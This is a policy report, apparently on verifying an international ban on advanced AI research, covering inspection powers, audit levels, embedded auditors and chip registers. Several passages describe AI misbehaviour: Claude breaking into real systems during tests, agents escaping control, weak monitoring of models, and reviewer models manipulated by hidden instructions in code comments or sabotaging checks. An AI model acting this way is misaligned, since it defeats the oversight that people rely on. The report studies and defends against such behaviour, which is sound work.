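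The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power of their own. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national authorities can demand documents and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions and inspect premises without warning. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The paper describes the office's powers over the makers of the riskiest models as similar, but Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, which deal with general-purpose models, mention documents, information and access to the model, including its source code, and do not mention entry to a building. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026.

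The Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market. A laboratory could therefore spend years on a new training method without coming under the Act. If a company later sold a general-purpose model that used the method, its technical documentation would have to describe how the company trained the model and how much compute that took. Officials might then recognise the method, but only after the research was finished.

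China's main rules have a similar gap. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), regulators can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Other laws are much broader. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The Chinese government could probably investigate a Chinese laboratory without new powers, but it would find it hard to convince the US government of its findings.

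### Evidence in another company or country

Subpoenas can reach beyond the company under audit. If a statute gave it the power, an American regulator could demand a contractor's invoices or a cloud provider's billing records without suspecting either of wrongdoing. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud providers to hand over data under their control even when it is stored abroad, although obtaining the contents of a customer's files normally requires a criminal warrant.

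Foreign investigators are likely to have trouble obtaining records held in China. The country's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If an American company sent part of a project to a Chinese contractor, each government could easily obtain only half of the correspondence. An international agreement would therefore need to require each country to use its own powers on behalf of the inspectorate and pass on the results.

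### Interviews and embedded auditors

Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires each country to task an agency with staying in touch with researchers who work near the restricted research areas, punishing violations, and receiving reports of accidental discoveries. The article does not mention searching premises or compelling anyone to hand over records, so each country would have to supply those powers under its own law.

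The draft also lacks a general duty to declare research projects. A possible model is the nuclear Additional Protocol, which strengthened the IAEA's inspection system from 1997. It requires a state to declare the nuclear fuel-cycle research that it funds or controls anywhere in the world, even if the work involves no nuclear material, but exempts theoretical and basic research. The same exemption for AI would leave out the university mathematicians in a split project, who may be doing the most important part.

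Article IX lists mechanisms that the inspectorate "could" use for international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on topics close to them. The inspectorate could also track where these people work, and embed American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

The draft does not settle whether a researcher may refuse an interview. It does let the researcher's own government oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. That protects people from bullying, but members of a secret state project are unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state. (Confidential reporting channels, which the draft also creates, would suit them better.)

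Some US businesses already have government inspectors stationed on site full time. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are on site. The slaughterhouse rule would be worth copying for AI research, because a laboratory would gain nothing by delaying access if its research had to stop whenever the auditor could not get in.

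Countries disagree more about who should send inspectors than about whether to have them. Another version of Article IX, on the website If Anyone Builds It, assigns the interviews and embedded auditors to an international agency. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for precedents in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The two states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases under bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body in 47 per cent of cases.

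They favour a new international organisation for AI, because hundreds of states cannot easily arrange to inspect one another and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The database records what states agreed to, so it is weak evidence of what works. The argument for an international body also fits the American-Chinese case less well, because each power would mainly want assurance about the other and would probably trust its own people most. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, each side used its own inspectors. Thirty Americans lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. However, these inspectors stayed outside the factories, and an embedded auditor would have to work inside the laboratory.

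Inspectors will be hard to recruit, whichever body sends them, because the leading AI companies would also like to hire auditors who can recognise a new training method. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at those companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Who can block a challenge inspection

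Embedded auditors cover only places the inspectorate already knows about. Article X provides challenge inspections for other sites. A member country with credible information about dangerous AI activity can ask the agreement's Executive Council to approve a visit. If the council approves, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, although a competent team could still hide a good deal. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the requesting and host countries, and the agreement's technical body keeps lists of approved names to avoid delay. No country has to accept more than 20 visits a year.

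Twenty visits is many more than the three or seven that American and Soviet negotiators argued over in 1963, but it is still a small number if the leads are poor. If intelligence agencies had 100 equally suspicious buildings in one country, and one of them held a secret laboratory, 20 visits would have a 20 per cent chance of including it.

The approval rule is a bigger weakness. The council decides by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. A government running a secret project would agree to a visit only if it expected the inspectors to find nothing. If it approved one request in ten, and inspectors who got in had a 90 per cent chance of finding the project, each request would have a 9 per cent chance of success. The real chance is probably lower, because the government would approve visits when the evidence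 had gone.

Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China this veto because no agreement can work without them, and neither would be likely to join if the other could send inspectors to its military sites at will. Both would also keep their own intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learns. The veto would do less harm in third countries, because the two governments may well agree about a suspicious data centre there. But it would give the most protection from inspection to the United States and China, which do most of the advanced AI research.

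Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a very different voting rule.

| Type of visit | Who can stop it | Time before inspectors get in | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, draft AI agreement | Either the United States or China | Up to 24 hours after approval | None, as the agreement is only a draft |
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Three quarters of a 41-member council | Up to about five days after notice | Never used |
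| Complementary access, nuclear Additional Protocol | No vote; IAEA staff decide | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit already under way at the same site | Regular |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accusing nor the accused country can vote, but no country has ever requested such an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such powers when a great power backs the suspect, so removing the veto would not be enough to make inspections happen.

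Domestic law can also reintroduce a veto. The 1998 American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. Congress might well attach the same conditions to an AI agreement, and any time spent getting a warrant would count against the 24 hours.

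The draft could not simply adopt the chemical convention's rule, because a two-member council would have no one left to vote once the accuser and the accused stepped aside. The INF Treaty is a closer model. For its first three years, it gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year that the other could not refuse. Inspectors could go only to places on an agreed list, which made the inspections easier to accept than a right to go anywhere. Still, the quota served the purpose of a veto by limiting how much either side could spy on or harass the other. The draft already has a quota, so the case for adding a veto is weaker than it looks.

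Complementary access does not require a vote. IAEA staff can ask to see more of a nuclear site to check that it holds no undeclared material, or visit other places to resolve doubts about a state's declaration. Their rights are narrower at places the state has never declared, where they must first take environmental samples, such as dust that might carry traces of uranium. They can look around, measure radiation and take any other steps the state agrees to only if the samples leave the question open. AI research leaves no such traces, so AI inspectors would need to read files from the start. The two-hour notice rule would be easier to apply to AI. An auditor at a declared laboratory could use it to see an unlisted building next door before anyone had time to empty it.

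Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation. The idea builds on existing practice, since they found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. It could work for a large training run on chips that the inspectorate monitors. But a team with sixteen unmonitored chips and a two-page note would not trigger an inspection, and inspectors could reach it only if some government were willing to make an accusation.

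## What auditors need to see and how secrets can be protected

An inspector in an AI laboratory will find more files than anyone could read, and a team doing prohibited work will not have labelled it as such. But testing a training method leaves several kinds of record, which an auditor can compare. The same files hold the company's most valuable secrets, so its government will be reluctant to show them to a rival government's inspectors.

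### What the records can prove

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository (the store of a team's programs and every saved change) | What a method does, who wrote it and when | That anyone ran it, or that the stored code is the code that ran |
| Experiment logs | The settings and results of each trial | That the log is complete and its labels honest |
| Job schedule (a data centre's list of tasks) | Who used how many chips, and for how long | What the chips were computing |
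| Research plans | What the team said it would do | What it then did |
| Internal messages | Why people did something | Anything they said aloud or on private phones |
| Training data | Which abilities the team wanted a model to learn | Which training method it used |
| Model checkpoints (copies saved during training) | What the model can do, which auditors can test | How the team achieved it |
| Payroll and contracts | Who worked for whom, and with what skills | What they worked on |

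In an invented case, a company has permission to build a model that finds tumours in medical scans. Four of its researchers use the project to hide tests of a new general-purpose training method, which the agreement prohibits. In their research plan, they promise better accuracy on scans and ask for 400 chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one H100 running for an hour.

The job schedule lists 30 jobs under the project's name, which used 2,000 chip-hours in total, five times the planned amount. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the published experiments behind half of Barnett's innovations used. But research often overruns, and a company with 100,000 H100s uses 2,000 chip-hours in just over a minute, so nobody would notice the excess without comparing the schedule with the plan.

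The experiment logs are more suspicious. The team ran the same comparison with the standard training method at four model sizes, measuring how well the models predicted text. Researchers do this to find out whether a general improvement will hold up at larger scale. The training data was ordinary web pages. The team could reply that a scan model has to write reports for doctors and learns to write from text.

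In the code repository, an auditor finds that a file named as an image-cleaning tool contains a new rule for adjusting a model's weights. Nothing in the rule is specific to images, but only an expert would notice that. The checkpoints are stronger evidence, because when the auditor loads one, it writes passable essays but cannot read a scan at all. In the messages, one researcher asks another to keep the results off the project's shared pages. Payroll records show that none of the four staff members has worked on medical images before. A contract pays a university group for "statistical advice", which may be a lead to another part of the project.

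An auditor who saw only the plan and the schedule, probably the two least sensitive records, would see a medical project that had gone over budget. The case depends on the logs, code and checkpoints, which are also the records a competitor would most want. Records that the team does not control, such as the schedule and payroll, are useful because the team would need help to alter them.

Scher would add a record that companies don't normally keep. High-risk organisations would regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no restricted research was under way or planned. In the invented case, five honest colleagues could sign without knowing what the scan team was doing. The signatures would be more useful against a large secret project, because several people would have to lie in writing to hide it.

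### Four levels of assurance

How many of these records an auditor sees depends on the kind of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of leading AI companies. The levels are meant for safety and security rather than research bans, but they differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company's own claims, which matters just as much for a ban. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

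| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the model from outside, some documents, written statements by staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, compute records, interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from many; policies that staff ignore | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
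| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, safety-related messages, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, tamper-evident records from the hardware up, short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

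At AAL-1, the scan team would go undetected, because the auditors would rely on written statements about how the company trains its models. At AAL-2, they would look at samples. If the company had 200 projects and the auditors examined 20 at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of examining the scan team's. AAL-3 would give them access to everything in the table of records, but its assurance about undisclosed training covers only major runs, and somebody would still have to decide to look at a small medical project.

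Only AAL-4 is meant to catch a relatively small run by a company that is trying hard to deceive. Several audit teams would work independently, chips would produce signed records of their own use, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting unaccounted-for compute. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think verifying cooperation between the United States and China might require it.

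In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An inspectorate set up today would therefore have to rely on methods whose advocates don't expect them to catch determined cheats.

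### Auditors already inside a company

The closest existing example of embedded auditors is at Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, the company announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had begun using Anthropic's internal tools with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They also received company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

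By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for two months on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The study was closest to AAL-2 in length and access.

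SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A government inspectorate would have its own legal powers, but it could easily be just as understaffed.

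METR's work also shows how much an auditor's judgement can depend on material the public never sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August with parts removed. They agreed on balance that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

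This was a light review that relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written about itself. The company could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Even so, reading the fuller version changed the reviewers' view of a safeguard.

A smaller difference concerned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, the company said that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was accurate, but an auditor checking a limit of two would need a more precise figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's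 Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July.

Auditors may also be unable to show others what convinced them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An inspectorate could use the same arrangement when reporting to governments that are not allowed to see a company's files.

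Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. That report was about AI agents escaping control inside the companies, whereas the autumn study was about how Anthropic does its research. An audit of research restrictions would also cover how a company does its research, which is the more sensitive subject.

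### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think governments could start with far deeper access than METR has had. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. Inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use. They could see nearly everything a head of security can see.

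Choussat and Khoja argue that this needs no new technology because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and log every experiment and computing job. Inspectors would need only permission to read these records. They would also stand beside staff, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

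They describe two kinds of restriction that inspectors could enforce this way:

- To stop AI systems from designing their successors, inspectors would pick out the jobs using the most compute and check whether they were research on capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work alone, and stop them from starting training runs.
- To limit post-training (the stages that follow pre-training), inspectors would measure how much more capable each stage made a model, and approve only certain subjects, such as medicine or safety.

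Checking the biggest jobs first would suit a ban on large training runs, but it would miss the scan team, whose 30 jobs would be near the bottom of any list sorted by size. An inspector who read the team's logs could well recognise the method, but would need a reason to open them.

Choussat and Khoja disagree with Brundage and colleagues, who think the most reliable audits are years away, because the two groups expect different amounts of cheating. Whole-lab inspection relies on monitoring systems that the companies already run. A company hiding something from its own government might leave those systems alone, but a government hiding something from another government could order the company to alter them. AAL-4 adds independent hardware records to guard against this. Choussat and Khoja think their scheme could support many years of delay while the two countries developed better technology.

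One precedent cited for such audits is the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads. Counting warheads takes far less interpretation than deciding whether a training rule is new, and the inspectors could do it without learning how to build a warhead.

#### Trade secrets

The most obvious objection is that inspectors would report everything they read to their own governments. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and a determined government could bribe an insider or hack the network. On this view, a country that raced ahead would lose little by allowing inspections, because its rival would soon obtain its methods anyway.

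This is plausible for a company's best-known methods, but less so for the rest of its files. A thief has to find the right document and may get caught, while an inspector would have authorized access and could search the files. The files may also include customers' data and military contracts.

Inspections to enforce research restrictions could also spread the prohibited methods. Scher lists keeping algorithms from spreading among the measures that make a ban hold, but an inspector from a rival country who discovers a prohibited training method learns how it works. The method might be short enough to describe in two pages, and the inspector's country might have a secret laboratory that could use it.

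#### Too many records

No team of human inspectors could read every message and log at a large AI company. Choussat and Khoja propose having AI systems, either the company's own agents or trusted ones from outside, read them and report possible violations to people. The company's own agents are a poor choice because the company trained them and could teach them to overlook certain things. Experiments on whether an outside system would do the job well enough have had mixed results so far.

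#### Projects outside the inspected companies

An inspector inside OpenAI or DeepSeek would learn nothing about a military laboratory in another city. Choussat and Khoja argue that auditors could look for such laboratories by tracking advanced chips. Few companies make these chips, so auditors could count nearly all of them from production and sales records and compare the total with what the inspected companies hold. They could also check satellite images and electricity use. If the United States or China refused inspection, the other could slow its AI work through export controls or sabotage.

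They are talking about *large* hidden projects, and the argument is reasonable for those. It does not cover the small cluster that Scher considers effectively undetectable, or the university group that needs no chips. Sabotage is also a response to a refusal, and it does not reveal what a hidden site is doing.

### How reliable AI reviewers are

Anthropic has shown that AI systems can search large volumes of records. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the AI agent used in the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and found that they included a fourth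 break-in.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed all of those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. So an inspectorate could probably have an AI system read a laboratory's logs. The July search failed because it never reached some of the relevant files, and an outside auditor's request led to their discovery. Finding four incidents that the company already knew about is also weak evidence of how many unknown ones the system would miss.

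Experiments with planted errors are a better test of that. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers started with six files of evidence about computer networks, all without defects, and made 24 altered copies, each with one of four kinds of visible defect. Some copies, for example, presented a summary as raw output from a device, and others included an observation that a later one contradicted. Two AI reviewers accepted all 24 copies. A simple program, written in advance to look for those kinds of defect, rejected all 24 and accepted the six originals.

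The reviewers used small, fast models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and stronger ones might do better. The program could recognise only the four defects it was built to find. An inspectorate would therefore want both fixed checks for every known trick, such as omitting a scheduled job from the experiment log, and an AI reader for the rest. It could also plant mock violations among the records to measure how many the AI reader misses.

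Reliability also varies with the model and the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four models on office work in regulated firms, including reconciliation, which means checking whether two sets of figures agree and how much they differ. On reconciliation, the two closed models scored 97 and 99 per cent. One open-weights model (a model that anyone can download and run) scored 92 per cent, and another scored only 32 per cent despite scoring 93 per cent across all tasks. This matters for an international audit because rival governments may only accept a model that both can examine and run on isolated machines, which probably means open weights. They would have to test it on the exact task, since a good average can hide a serious weakness.

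Even an accurate AI system can create a lot of work for human inspectors. Suppose a system reads a million documents, 30 of which concern a prohibited project. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 27 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. An inspector who spent five minutes on each would need about 21 weeks to check them all. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare. Inspectors can shorten the work by starting with the flags the system is most confident about, provided that it reports its confidence and that flags with higher confidence are more likely to be right.

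None of these tests involved people trying to fool the AI reviewer. A researcher could hide instructions to it in a code comment, or write a new method to look like an old one. Scher, who ranks AI-assisted code review first among the mechanisms for declared organisations, warns that the reviewing system must resist such manipulation and must not sabotage the check. Outside inspectors would also need proof that the review ran every time it should have.

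### Getting the finding without the secret

Daley thinks the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this "filterability". In his view, an agreement should not depend on inspectors promising to ignore what they don't need to know. He illustrates the difficulty with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and which may sit in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

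Without a separation like this, he expects a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which raises more doubt about its compliance, and politicians in the rival country respond by demanding more access. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more information from the same data. Even repeated statements that a laboratory has obeyed the rules, with no other detail, could reveal how often it runs experiments.

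Daley cites a 2026 experiment on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He takes it to show that leakage can be measured. He still considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, and no safeguard inside an agreement can limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

#### Managed access and clean rooms

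The oldest method is managed access, in which the two sides agree on limits to what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff at an inspected site may cover equipment, clear papers from offices and log off computers. In an AI laboratory, the same measures would hide the evidence inspectors need.

The limits therefore have to cover who reads the files and where. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies could also forbid note-taking, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. These rules prevent copying, but a good researcher can still remember a training method.

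Random sampling also limits exposure. If inspectors read one in ten of all job logs, chosen at random, nine tenths stay private. The scan team ran 30 jobs, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. Sampling one project in ten would give only a 10 per cent chance of selecting the team's project. Sampling logs is more likely to detect a project that produces many of them. The sample would contain three of the team's logs on average, and the inspectors would still have to recognise what they were.

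A clean room keeps the files away from people altogether. The company loads its records onto isolated computers, an agreed program examines them, and only the agreed result leaves the room. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both countries have verified, together with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. According to the paper, this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machines. The program can also examine only the records it is given.

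#### AI systems that report only a finding

The program in the clean room could be an AI system. Scher describes one that would read code, logs and research documents and report only that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm, without explaining how the algorithm works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that systems for this kind of work were one to four years away and said they would need to become harder to manipulate.

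AI auditors would also have to keep secrets, and language models are bad at that. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and asked them to write stories without revealing it. A guesser then chose between two options, so random guesses would be right half the time. The guesser was right 78 per cent of the time with stories by Claude Opus 4.6 and 42 per cent with stories by GPT-5.4. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, the figure for GPT-5.4 fell to 9 per cent. This avoidance also leaks the word, because someone who knew about it could pick the other option and be right 91 per cent of the time.

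An AI reader should therefore not report in free text. If it can answer only yes or no, each answer reveals at most one bit of information. The number of questions inspectors can ask would also need a limit, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. Daley wants designers to test for this leakage from repeated queries.

If an AI reader answered only "yes" when asked whether a laboratory had cheated, that would not persuade the laboratory's own government, and a person would eventually have to read the file. The AI reader would therefore mainly protect the secrets of laboratories that had complied, since no person would read their files unless it raised a false alarm.

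#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can sometimes remove the need to trust someone to read private data. In the basic approach described in Lawfare, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Researchers have built such proofs for training a model, for running one, and for audits that can be written as ordinary computations.

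A computation could check whether a training run used only methods on the approved list. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint of its code, which fixes the code without revealing it, and then prove that the code passes this check. The proof would cover only that run, so the company could still have done another run without disclosing it.

Whether a method would be a material advance toward ASI depends on an expert's judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checks which rely on an outside source of answers, such as an expert, a laboratory test or a database, cannot, in general, be zero knowledge.

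The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones, in which anyone can look up one cell at a time. A company claims to know a row that is all zeros and wants to convince an inspector without revealing which row it is. A cheat could pick any row, pretend it was all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. To tell the two apart, the inspector has to look up cells in the row, and so has to know which row it is. Similarly, an inspector who wanted an independent expert's opinion of a secret training method would have to describe the method to the expert.

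The result applies to checks in general, so particular questions may still have private proofs. To get around the result, Chiesa and colleagues also propose that the expert digitally sign each judgement. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a genuine signed judgement in its favour, without showing the inspector its method. The expert does see the method, however, and could lie. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on a person or panel that both trusted to judge prohibited research honestly and keep the methods secret.

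## Accounting for chips and computing time at declared sites

To judge a training method, somebody has to see it. Auditors can count chips, and the hours those chips work, without seeing any method at all, so a company or a rival government may find counting easier to accept. The purpose is to find computing that a site has left out of its records. Compute accounting compares the computing a site could have done with the computing its records explain. It has four steps:

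1. Build a register of AI chips from the records of the companies that make and sell them.
2. Count the chips at each declared site.
3. Reconcile the count with the register.
4. Compare the computing those chips could have done with the jobs in the site's log.

### From the factory to the server

The register should start at the factory, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Each entry would give a chip's serial number, model, owner and location, and the owner would report every later sale, move, repair or scrapping. If buyers and sellers both have to report a sale, neither can falsify the entry alone. Customs declarations provide a third account of chips that cross a border.

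Nobody outside the industry has such a list today. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip Nvidia sells, because the company doesn't consistently break down its sales by model. To work out who owns the chips, it relies largely on companies' comments about their earnings and on analysts' figures. An inspectorate with legal powers could demand the sales ledgers instead, but a maker's ledger may not show the final owner. US authorities have uncovered schemes that used shell companies or misdeclared shipments to export Nvidia chips illegally to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The inspectorate would therefore also need records from resellers and later owners.

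At the site, inspectors would read the serial numbers and open a random sample of servers to check that the chips are really inside. An invented data centre might produce this reconciliation:

| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed in the register for this site | 20,260 |
| Working in servers | 20,000 |
| Spares in the storeroom | 90 |
| Returned to the maker, which confirms it | 120 |
| Scrapped, with the remains kept for inspection | 30 |
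| Unexplained | 20 |

Twenty missing chips out of 20,260 is a discrepancy of only 0.1 per cent, but if they are H100s, they exceed the draft agreement's limit of sixteen for unmonitored clusters. Inspectors would therefore have to trace each missing serial number. They should be just as interested in a chip that is on site but not in the register, because it means the register has missed at least one sale and probably others.

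### How much a register can miss

US export controls give some idea of how well sales records track chips when buyers want to hide them. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.) The central figure is roughly a third of China's computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. It would be enough for about 41,000 clusters of sixteen H100s.

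Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from one American prosecution involving servers made by Supermicro. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. The range of plausible values is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

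These chips are missing from American records, but Chinese records may include them. Selling them inside China is legal, so many may be in data centres the Chinese government knows about, and an agreement could offer an amnesty to owners who registered them. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many chips would stay hidden under an agreement. It is better evidence that a register built only from makers' and exporters' records could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

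Much smaller leaks would matter for research. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips are too few to notice in Epoch's total, but enough to fill three clusters of sixteen.

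#### The missing Megaspeed chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg reporters compared its imports with what Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's sites. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's staff had catalogued servers equivalent to some 86,000, according to passages that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch counts the 50,000-chip difference as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most of those chips seem to belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

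Nvidia replied that it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reported that Megaspeed denied breaking any law and that Bloomberg itself found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Some of the missing chips could have been in transit, in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

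In November 2026, US officials confirmed a criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed and said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the cut-off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Malaysian officials began checking whether chips had been re-exported from Malaysia (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

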